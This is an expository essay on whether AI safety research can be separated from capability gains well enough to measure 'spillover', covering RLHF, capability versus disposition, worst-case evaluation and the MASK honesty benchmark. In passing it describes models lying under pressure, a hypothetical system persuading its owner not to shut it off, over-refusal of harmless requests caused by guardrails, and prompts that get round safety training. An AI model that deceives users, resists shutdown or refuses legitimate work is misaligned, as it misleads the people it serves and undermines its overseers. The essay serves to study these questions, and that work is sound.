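# Can AI Safety Be Separated from AI Capability Well Enough to Measure Spillover?

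## What capability spillover is and why it has to be measured

Capability spillover is the gain in AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect. For example, a team that stops a chatbot from inventing facts may find that it also answers ordinary questions better. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls such gains "capabilities externalities", after the economists' word for effects on people outside a transaction. The gain may be welcome or unwelcome. More capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, as the textbook summary *Safety and General Capabilities* notes, but they may also become better at deceiving people.

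The size of the gain matters most when a government has to decide what to share. Suppose researchers in one state develop a training method that makes AI systems less likely to resist a shutdown command, and a rival state asks for it. The first state has a selfish reason to agree, since a runaway system in the rival's data centres could do damage far beyond the rival's borders. But if the method also makes systems better at planning or writing code, sharing it gives the rival those improvements too.

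Nuclear powers have faced a version of this decision. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a warhead. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why this was possible: both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Presumably it also helped that the devices did not increase a bomb's yield. Many AI safety techniques, however, are training procedures that alter the same network that holds the system's skills. Nobody can tell how much capability such a procedure adds just by inspecting it, so the effect has to be measured.

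### Capability, safety and disposition

"Capability" has a broad and a narrow sense, and much of the disagreement about spillover comes from switching between them. In the broad sense, a capability is anything a system can do, including behaving as its users or developers want. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) offers a workable test: a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task if it tried.

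General capability is narrower and means competence across many ordinary tasks, such as knowledge, reasoning and planning. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it as accuracy on typical tasks, sequential decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. They explicitly exclude "all mathematically definable tasks" because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds (roughly) that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Their definition therefore depends heavily on which tasks count as typical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes present capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. A single score for general capability therefore averages over tasks that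 somebody picked, and another person could reasonably have picked others.

A safety property is a feature of a system that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Honesty and corrigibility are two examples. Corrigibility is the extent to which a system tolerates or helps people who correct it, for instance by shutting it down or changing its goals.

Not everyone in the field uses "safety" this way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI researchers for equating safety with a system's doing what its makers intended, which safety engineers in other fields treat as separate. For example, a kettle meets its requirement if it boils water on demand, but the cut-out that stops it from boiling dry is a safety feature, and a kettle can have either without the other. If safety just meant meeting the requirement, every improvement in boiling would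 count as an improvement in safety, and it would be hard to tell whether safety work had spilled over into capability or the reverse.

Many, but not all, safety properties are dispositions, which much of the literature calls propensities. A disposition is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. The model has the capability but not the disposition. Risk assessors need to know about both, so *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capability tests, which find out what harm a system could do, from propensity tests, which find out how likely it is to do it.

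There is a mathematical version of the contrast. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of educational testing, in which the probability of passing a test item is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness with which the odds change, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For dispositions that is the wrong shape, because a system can have too much of one as well as too little. So they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

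P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ now stands for the strength of the disposition and A is a scaling factor. Success is likely only while θ lies between the limits b₁ and b₂.

One of their illustrations is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system picks the 1% chance of $500, an over-cautious one picks the certain $10, and only a system with a moderate attitude to risk picks the 50% chance of $30, which has the highest average payoff.

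Romero-Alvarado and colleagues show that when the upper limit b₂ goes to infinity, the second formula reduces to the first. On this model, a capability is a trait that a system cannot have too much of. This is convenient for measurement, but it also gives some reason to doubt that capabilities and dispositions are different in kind.

In their experiments, systems with similar capability profiles but different dispositions performed differently, in predictable ways. Capability and disposition together also predicted performance better than either did alone. They tested modest dispositions: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They also kept the questions easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. The result therefore doesn't prove that honesty or corrigibility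 can be separated from skill as cleanly on hard tasks.

### Preference training

Hendrycks and Mazeika, like Bucknall and colleagues, illustrate spillover with the technique of training a model on judgements of which answers are better. A system produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person or another AI model marks which is better. Engineers collect many thousands of these comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance of being preferred, much as a gap in Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game. The engineers then train the original system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called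 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are human, and RLAIF when they are AI models.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences had both a safety purpose and a capability purpose from the beginning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. The safety motive was the worry that AI systems would pursue objectives out of line with human values. The capability motive was that many useful tasks have goals too complex to specify, and that getting past this obstacle would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do. The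 two motives appear in neighbouring paragraphs, with no mention of a tension between them.

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, the company's large language model at the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that human raters preferred answers from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The trained models also improved in ways that nearly anyone would count as safety. On tasks where answers should use only a supplied text, they made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The team found no significant improvement on measures of social bias.

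The technique had large commercial consequences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with enabling ChatGPT's success, but describes it as now one of several components of the training that follows pretraining. He calls its direct effect on capabilities a "smaller bump" and says it mainly changes style, making answers concise, warm and on topic. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) attributes its commercial value to the fact that it trains models to be helpful and reduces outputs such as insults, which companies want to avoid whatever they think about catastrophic risk.

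Raters strongly preferred the models' outputs after the safety technique was applied, but Ouyang and colleagues also found that scores fell on several public language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning performance given up to make a system behave better, and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. The same models therefore show a large spillover if capability is measured by what users prefer, and a small loss if it is measured by those tests.

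### What a measurement needs

A figure for spillover means little until whoever produces it has settled five things.

1. A definition of safety, and a way to score it. The score can miss the property even when the definition is good. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that asking a language model what it would do in a described scenario reveals little about what it will do as an agent, with tools, a stream of messy inputs and the power to act. They concede that their evidence is preliminary, but a spillover estimate that rests on a questionnaire inherits the doubt.

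2. A definition of capability, and a way to score it. This includes the choice of tasks, for the reason that GPT-3's case makes plain.

3. A rule that combines the two scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a ratio of safety to general capability, and there are other options. Take a method that adds 20 points of safety and 2 of capability, and another that adds 5 points of safety and none of capability. The first wins if the rule is to take the larger gain in safety. It loses if any gain in capability disqualifies a method.

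4. A baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. One could compare a preference-trained model with the same model before the training, with the same model after the next-best training, or with the model its makers would have built a year later anyway. If imitating well-written dialogues would have produced nearly as good a chatbot, most of the apparent spillover disappears.

5. A named recipient. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish a gain in the best capability anywhere in the world, which one can call frontier spillover, from a gain in a rival's capability relative to one's own, or rival spillover. These can move separately. When a leading state hands over a technique that it already uses, the frontier stays where it was and the gap narrows. When two equal rivals invent a technique together and both adopt it, the frontier advances and the gap may not change at all.

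The rival and frontier figures are not interchangeable. A state that wants to know what it would be giving away mostly needs the rival figure, while a researcher worried about the overall pace of AI development needs the frontier figure.

### Conceptual, statistical and causal separability

All of this assumes that safety and capability are two different things. People who assert or deny this may be making any of three claims.

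Safety and capability are conceptually separable if the meaning of one doesn't already include the other. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common notion of alignment on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Under that notion, aligning a system means making it better at carrying out tasks, so no experiment could separate alignment from capability, and none is needed to show that they overlap. By contrast, knowing how to make a bioweapon and being inclined to help someone make one are plainly different concepts.

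Statistical separability concerns whether, across many models, the ones that score well on a safety property also score well on capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika tested this for anomaly detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in the training data, which they count as a safety goal because it can warn operators before something goes wrong. They plotted it against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and found that the two rose together among ordinary models.

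Two properties of a system are causally separable if an engineer can change one without changing the other. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports a training method that raised the average rate of successful defence above 98%, across 20 types of attack on four models, while performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held steady. The paper focuses on lost capability, but the same before-and-after comparison would reveal a gain just as well. It would miss changes in any capability that the developers didn't think to test.

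Two properties can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anomaly detection and accuracy pass the conceptual test because they are distinct ideas, but fail the statistical test because they correlate across ordinary models. They pass the causal test because some methods improve detection without simply raising accuracy, as the same plot shows.

Spillover can also occur when safety and capability are uncorrelated. Suppose half the world's laboratories train their models to refuse dangerous requests and half do not, with strong and weak models in both groups, so that refusal and general capability show no correlation. Suppose also that the only known way to instil refusal makes a model much better at following complicated instructions. A government that had looked only at the correlation would think it could share the refusal technique without making a rival's models more capable, when in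 fact the technique would also improve their ability to follow complicated instructions.

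## The claim that safety properties are themselves capabilities

A simple argument suggests that safety and capability are not two things at all. Take a chess program. The programmer intends it to win at chess, so a version that wins more often does more of what the programmer intended. It is better aligned with that intention, and it is also a more capable chess player. In general form, the argument runs:

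1. A system is aligned to the extent that it does what its developer or user intends.
2. Developers and users intend it to perform its tasks competently.
3. So, other things being equal, a more competent system is a more aligned one.

Chatbots seem to fit the pattern too. GPT-4's answers are closer to what people want than GPT-3's were, and much of the improvement comes from using more computing power, which few people would call safety research.

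Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view in their experimental work, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained chatbots at Anthropic by RLHF and mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In their discussion, they remark that aligned behaviour is just another capability, which a large model can learn alongside coding or summarising.

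If every safety property were a capability in the sense that matters to a rival, a state could not share safety research that works without strengthening that rival. But each step of the argument for this claim depends on a particular reading of its terms.

Many alignment researchers use "aligned" to describe what a system is trying to do, rather than what it achieves. In that sense, a chess program that tries to win but loses every game is perfectly aligned and just bad at chess, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 2 also applies only to competence that somebody wanted. If the chess program became good at persuading its owner not to switch it off, it would be more competent but no better aligned.

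The conclusion is also about alignment with somebody's intentions, which is not the same as safety. When a user asks for malware, a system that writes it well is more aligned with that user's intentions and more dangerous to everyone else. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly on one did worse than chance at judging the other.

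### Three meanings of "capability"

If "capability" means anything a system can do, then honest behaviour is a capability by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Lying, refusing a dangerous request and carrying one out are also capabilities in this sense. A government therefore can't use the claim to work out whether a method for training honesty would also help a rival write better code.

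If "capability" instead means general capability, the definitions alone don't determine whether safety properties are capabilities. A method that makes a system more honest may raise its scores in mathematics and planning, lower them, or leave them unchanged. Bai and colleagues found that their alignment training raised large models' scores on standard language tests but lowered those of small models. If aligned behaviour and general competence were the same, the direction of the effect could not depend on model size.

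The overlap is still likely to be large for a general assistant, because its intended tasks include nearly everything. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences over summaries, answers and code can amount to training it to be more intelligent. They suggest modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. How much preference training improves capabilities would then depend on what the raters are judging.

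Other people use "capability" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, which includes whatever buyers want. Truthfulness counts because chatbots that confidently assert falsehoods are hard to sell. A cheaper chip also counts, even though it isn't a skill of the model. Whether a particular safety property counts is then an empirical question about the market. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers, but it may pay nothing extra for one that would decline to seize power in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. A system with the skills of a good scientist and no conscience would be profitable for as long as its owners could control it.

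If "capability" means anything a system can do, the claim is true by definition, at least where the safety property is a way of behaving. If it means commercial value, the claim is true by definition for safety properties that are commercially valuable. If it means general competence, the claim is empirical. Proving the claim in the first sense therefore doesn't show that a rival will gain in planning and coding, which are part of general competence.

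### Ability and disposition

One reply is that the argument confuses what a system can do with what it tends to do. The reply relies on Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's test for a capability, which is whether a model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin develop a detailed version of this test in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their version.

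Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference between performance and ability with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could have the ability and still get some wrong in poor light. He could also get them all right without having it, because he has memorised these particular vases or is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Language models raise the same problem. If a user tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the chatbot gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

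They therefore need a way to tell whether a model is trying, preferably one that doesn't assume it has a mind. On their account, a model tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing this by varying the input. A model that is adding will change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and will keep it when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. The chatbot with the standing order outputs 57 even when 23 becomes 24, so it was not trying to add. An evaluator discards the answers on which the model wasn't trying, checks whether it reliably succeeds on the rest, and repeats this with different prompts and settings. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one of them.

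Philosophers have analysed dispositions in a similar way. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) quotes David Lewis's version, in which a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. A fragile glass, for example, would break if struck. Both analyses describe what would happen under some condition, but for an ability the condition is that the system tries, while for a disposition it is that something happens to the system.

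A model has the ability to be honest if it would reliably report what it takes to be true whenever it tried to, and the disposition to be honest if it does report this when asked. A habitual liar can have the full ability and lack the disposition, so honesty as a safety property is more than the ability to be honest.

The distinction also changes how one describes preference training. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, RLHF doesn't affect whether a model would succeed if it tried. It affects how often the model tries. They give several reasons for thinking that a model trained not to produce hate speech is still able to:

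- RLHF involves few updates to the network compared with earlier training.
- The usual algorithms penalise large departures from the model's original outputs.
- A little further training easily undoes the effect.
- The right prompt gets round it.

If they are correct, a technique for refusing such requests gives a rival almost no new skill. They recommend separately measuring the tendency to try. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers a way to do this for a range of dispositions. Evaluators use written instructions to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3, without changing the network.

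Harding and Sharadin raise one of the reply's weaknesses themselves. If RLHF worked perfectly, no prompt could make the model try to produce hate speech, and most people would say that the model could no longer produce it. But the model might still succeed if it tried, in which case it has the ability under their definition. They mention a possible fix, which is to say that a model can do X only if some action that would typically result in X is practically available to it. They suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model performs the action. But then ability depends partly on how likely the model is to do something, which is a disposition. The distinction between ability and disposition is clear while safety training is imperfect, as all present training is, but it blurs as the training approaches perfection.

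Another weakness of this distinction is that many useful dispositions require abilities. A system disposed to warn its operators of danger has to be able to recognise danger, and research that teaches it to do so may improve its judgement about much else. The disposition to warn is distinct from the skill of recognising danger, but engineers may have to supply both at once.

Evaluators see only outputs. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and avoids inferring intent. On that definition, a model that refuses every question in the protocol lacks the capability. But Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. They show that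 reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions.

The same difficulty can create the appearance of spillover. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with no instruction training that cannot answer in the format required by a false-belief test, which checks whether the subject understands that another person can believe something untrue. The model may still show this understanding in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. If preference training then taught it to answer in the right format, its score would jump, and a before-and-after comparison would record a gain in capability even though the model already had the competence.

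A philosopher of ability would call that gain spurious, but a rival that wants working software might not, since a skill that a model never displays is of little use. The field has no agreed definition of capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers mostly rely on an implicit idea that a capable model is one that does well on certain tasks. It sets out several alternatives, including one under which a model can add if any circuit inside it can add, even if that circuit is never active.

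### Intellectual and moral virtues

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply differently, drawing on Aristotle and Hume. They argue that moral virtues are distinct from intellectual ones, and that an agent can be knowledgeable, inquisitive, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just, kind or averse to power. Their reply treats "capability" as general competence, which is the sense in which the original argument proves least.

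One objection is that more intelligent systems might become more moral. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports the argument that intelligence correlates with cooperative behaviour in humans. A stronger version is that moral truths exist and a good enough reasoner will discover them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) identifies three assumptions in this version: moral claims can be true or false, reason can find out which are true, and the true ones are good for humans if AI systems apply them. Philosophers dispute the first two. They also disagree about which moral code is best, so nobody can predict how a system that had discovered the correct one would treat people.

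Even if all three assumptions were true, a system might know what is right and not care. *Safetywashing* quotes the observation that sociopaths are intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to act morally. It also finds that scores on a test of moral knowledge closely track general capability, while scores on some other machine ethics tests do not. We would expect this pattern if knowing about morality were an intellectual achievement and behaving morally were not, but the pattern can't establish that explanation.

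The distinction isn't perfectly clean. Aristotle thought that nobody could be fully good without practical wisdom, which he considered an intellectual virtue. Hendrycks and Mazeika give similar modern examples. An agent with a better model of the world is less likely to cause unwanted side effects, and one that plans further ahead may be more careful about irreversible actions. Because foresight makes a well-meaning agent safer but a badly disposed one more effective, they describe the effect of intelligence on safety as mixed.

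Moral virtue also doesn't correspond neatly to safety. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models trained to follow different constitutions, which are lists of principles that an AI judge uses to mark a model's answers. Models trained on a constitution based on virtue ethics did especially well on general safety. But they did worse on measures of existential risk as the training intensified, which did not happen with several other constitutions, including a generic safety one. Training a model to be subordinate to human authority lowered existential risk but made the model easier to talk into other unsafe behaviour. If safety properties can conflict in this way, it is hard to see how they could all be the same thing as general competence.

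### Worst cases and averages

Even so, safety might differ from capability mainly in what a researcher has to prove. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws two contrasts. Mainstream AI research demonstrates that a system can do something, while safety research has to demonstrate that nobody can make the system do something. Mainstream research also reports average performance, while safety research has to put a limit on the worst case. The contrasts are independent, since a team can concentrate on worst cases but publish only its successes, or look for hazards but report only the average result of its attacks.

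A score of 99.9% would be excellent on most benchmarks, but Navaie argues that the remaining 0.1% is more informative for a safety claim, because the claim has to rule out those failures. Navaie draws an analogy to commercial aviation, where regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but doesn't propose this as a target for AI, since nobody has the base rates to set such a figure.

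Testing alone could not establish such a figure. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so establishing a rate of one in a billion requires about three billion tests with no failures. The tests would also have to resemble real use, including use by people trying to break the system. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of a general-purpose system.

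A method that raises reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts failures by a factor of ten but adds only 0.09 percentage points to an average score. Such a method could be a major safety advance and still show little spillover on a capability benchmark.

Eliminating rare failures could matter a great deal on long tasks. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a failure at any step ruins it, and failures are independent. At 99.9% reliability per step, the system finishes about 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it finishes about 90% of the time. If the failures that safety researchers eliminate also interrupt ordinary work, worst-case research could have a large capability spillover that short benchmarks would miss. The spillover may be negligible if those failures occur only when an attacker provokes them.

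It is also unclear whether Navaie's contrasts separate two kinds of property or just two standards of evidence. Dangerous-capability tests often try to show that a model lacks an ability, such as the ability to design a pathogen. Harding and Sharadin fit this difference into a single account of capability. On their account, how reliably a model must do something to count as able to do it depends on what the thing is, and for hate speech one instance may be enough to worry about.

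Much safety research doesn't meet the stricter standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence about a field. Still, a funder who counted only papers with worst-case or adversarial results as safety research would have excluded six of the ten.

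### Proposals to redraw the line

Some researchers accept that the usual labels overlap and try to draw a better line between them. One proposal sorts research by its aims and methods instead of its effects, because effects are hard to foresee, as when Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life. Research counts as alignment research to the degree that it targets rare, worst-case behaviour and tries to understand what happens inside a network. Engineering that raises average performance counts as capabilities research. Most work in machine learning improves some narrow application and counts as neither.

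This may help someone choosing a research career or awarding grants. It is less helpful to a government assessing a finished technique, because work near the alignment end can still have large side effects. For example, engineers who understand how a network works inside may use that knowledge to design a better one.

A second proposal is to drop the labels and list a technique's effects on each risk separately. For example, scalable oversight methods help people check AI work that is too difficult for them to check unaided. Better checking gives a system more accurate feedback, which reduces the risk that it learns the wrong goal. It also makes the system easier to sell, which might bring forward misuse or an arms race. The list is more detailed than a single "safety" score, and the results with virtue-based constitutions suggest that the detail is necessary. But it provides no way to weigh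 a reduction in one risk against an increase in another, so two governments could agree on every entry and still disagree about whether to share the technique.

Others would judge a technique by who will use it, since they think no technique is safe in itself. An obedient system will help its user build an unsafe system if asked, and a truthful one will give that user accurate answers. Harding and Sharadin draw a related distinction between what a model can do and what a person can do with it. They note that an inexperienced programmer might be able to create malware with the help of a model that cannot create it alone. A state deciding what to give a rival clearly has to consider who will use it. But no laboratory can measure how safe a technique would be in the rival's hands from the technique alone, because that depends on what the rival already has and intends to do.

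In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two goals within safety work, alignment and capability control. Alignment, as they use the word, depends on context. An answer may be appropriate in a classroom and illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context. For example, a model should never give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. Developers can impose such limits by filtering the training data, changing the trained network, or placing filters and permissions around the finished system.

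Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. A model with a suppressed capability still has the knowledge but does not output it, which is roughly what Harding and Sharadin think preference training achieves. Removal is a counterexample to the claim that safety properties are capabilities, even if "capability" means anything a system can do. A model that has never learned how to enhance a pathogen is safer because it lacks that ability. A rival that adopts the removal method gains no skill directly from it and may lose some.

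They conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss that people blame on alignment. As evidence they point to models that refuse harmless requests, a fault that comes from safety guardrails rather than from any inability to follow the user's intent. Developers usually train for both goals at once, so isolating the cause is difficult. But if the conjecture is right, a single spillover figure for "safety training" could be badly misleading, because a gain from alignment and a loss from capability control might cancel out and lead an evaluator to report no effect.

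Critics can object that a perfectly aligned model would need no hard limits. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that the limits are needed as a backstop because attackers would still try to disguise the context. A more serious objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove in pieces. Vaccine developers need the same virology as someone making a weapon, and a model may be able to infer a missing fact from harmless ones. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that perfect removal is difficult but reply that making dangerous knowledge harder to extract is still worthwhile. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it leaves open how far developers can remove a dangerous capability without damaging useful ones, a question about causal separability that only experiments can answer.

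### What "partly definitional" concedes

If the link between safety and capability is partly definitional, experiments cannot settle some disputes about spillover. Two researchers can agree on every result and still disagree about whether RLHF was safety research, because one defines alignment as doing what users want and the other defines it as not trying to harm them. Similarly, a treaty that allowed states to share safety research only if it added no capability would be nearly useless unless it defined capability. Under the broadest definition, states could not share a method for making systems honest.

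Even if safety properties are capabilities, the amount of spillover can still be measurable, and a safety technique need not improve a rival's planning and coding. Suppose a method raises the share of shutdown commands that a system obeys from 70% to 95%, while its coding and planning scores stay the same. One official calls this a gain in capability, because customers will pay for systems they can control, and another calls it a gain in safety. They agree on all the numbers, and neither has reason to expect better code from the rival. If the coding score had also risen by ten points, the rival could expect a similar improvement whichever word the officials used.

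## Helpfulness, honesty and controllability taken apart

Obeying a shutdown command is a single behaviour that an evaluator can count. Developers mostly train for broader properties, such as helpfulness, honesty and controllability. Each has several parts, some of which are really general capability, so a safety score that adds them together will rise even if the model has only become more competent.

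### Helpfulness

Many developers describe a well-behaved assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless". In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI system by those three words, partly because they are easy to remember. By their definition, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at any harmless task and does it concisely and efficiently. It also asks for details it needs and ideally redirects ill-informed requests, such as a request to build a website in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions and a very poor choice for websites.

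An assistant that meets this description needs the general competence to understand what the user wants and provide it, as well as the disposition to do so. Askell and colleagues likewise note that a perfectly aligned agent can still fail through ignorance or inability.

Suppose an answer is good only when the assistant understands the request, has the skill to fulfil it and actually tries, and that these three are independent. Two assistants each understand 80% of requests. The first has the skill for 90% and tries on 50%, while the second has the skill for 50% and tries on 90%, so both give good answers 36% of the time. One developer then trains the first assistant to try on 90% of requests, and another developer raises the second assistant's skill to 90%. Both assistants become equally more helpful, giving good answers about 65% of the time, but only the second developer's technique would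 make a rival's models more skilful.

We can't distinguish these two developers using preference judgements. Askell and colleagues showed people two replies and typically had them pick the more helpful and honest one. A rater who sees a bad reply doesn't know whether the model misunderstood, lacked the skill or didn't try, and couldn't record the reason on the form anyway. Training on these choices therefore rewards better understanding, more skill and more willingness, along with whatever the rater took to be honesty.

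Other experiments partly separate these parts. Before trying training, Askell and colleagues placed a prompt of about 4,600 words in front of each request, containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. A prompt doesn't change the network, so it can teach the model little about programming. But this one made models considerably better at picking the better response in tests of helpfulness, honesty and harm avoidance. On a test of writing Python functions, large models did about as well with the prompt as without it, while small models did worse, perhaps because the long text confused them.

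For the large models, then, the prompt changed which responses they favoured without changing their coding skill. This is good evidence of causal separability, though picking the better response in a test is not quite the same as behaving well. The benefit also grew with model size, so a disposition to help seems to be more useful in a more competent model.

Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting could take a model beyond the performance shown in its training data. They expected preference training to do better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarising. Raters can often recognise a better summary than they could write, so they can reward skill that no demonstrator has. This is one reason to expect more capability spillover from preference training than from a prompt with the same purpose.

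A remark by Bai and colleagues suggests a way to estimate how much of a gain is new skill. A plain language model usually does better on a task when its prompt includes a few worked examples, which clarify the task. They write that one might hope a truly helpful model would do as well without examples as an unaligned model does with them.

Suppose a plain model scores 50 without examples in its prompt and 65 with them. If the preference-trained version scores 64 without examples, the training has probably taught the model to recognise what users want, and a rival that already knows how to write good prompts would gain little. If it scores 80, at least some of the improvement is probably new skill. This estimate is rough because a better prompt might have raised the plain model's score above 65.

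### Accuracy, calibration and honesty proper

Askell and colleagues say an honest assistant should give accurate information, be calibrated (right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence), and be honest about its own abilities and internal state. Their appendix defines honesty differently, as always trying to convey accurate information and to avoid deceiving people. A model that sincerely repeats a common error meets the second definition but not the first.

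Truthfulness can usefully be split into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the world, calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and honest in the strict sense if it says what it believes. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it says "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. If it says "Canberra" only because a user pressed it to, it is dishonest, but a test that checks only whether answers are correct will give it full marks.

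These parts also call for different techniques. Askell and colleagues suggest that honesty training could use a search engine to improve accuracy. A search engine would make a model's answers more accurate, including its answers about chemistry or rocket motors, but it would not stop the model from contradicting what it had found.

### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It defines lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intention that someone else accept it as true. Applying this definition to a language model requires knowing what the model believes. Whether models have beliefs is disputed, so as a practical substitute the paper uses the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise.

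The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps.

1. The evaluators give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which the truth conflicts with some other goal. The resulting text is the sort that could mislead somebody, such as a press statement.
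2. They put the same question to the model neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the answers don't agree, they record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model extracts the claim made in each answer, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, and one that matches it is honest. Evasions and missing beliefs count as neither.

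Comparing the belief with the known answer gives a separate score for accuracy. The designers left out prompts that claim to present new evidence, since these might change what a model believes instead of tempting it to lie. They also left out obvious fiction and matters of opinion. Only outright falsehoods count, so a model that misleads by omission isn't penalised.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models widely used in early 2025. Well-known models lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples, and none of the leading models was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest.

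Two checks support the labels. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure on it, and its report of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of cases.

However, the honesty score doesn't completely separate honesty from competence. It is one minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *MASK*, such responses make up about 25–35% of the total. Larger models also hold consistent beliefs more often, which gives them more chances to lie.

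Suppose a small model has stable beliefs on 60% of the examples and a large one on 90%, and each lies on half of those. The small model scores 70% for honesty and the large one 55%, though both are equally disposed to lie. Such an effect could account for some of the negative correlation. In a summary of their work, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers report that other versions of the honesty measure gave slightly weaker but still negative correlations. They are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it declines.

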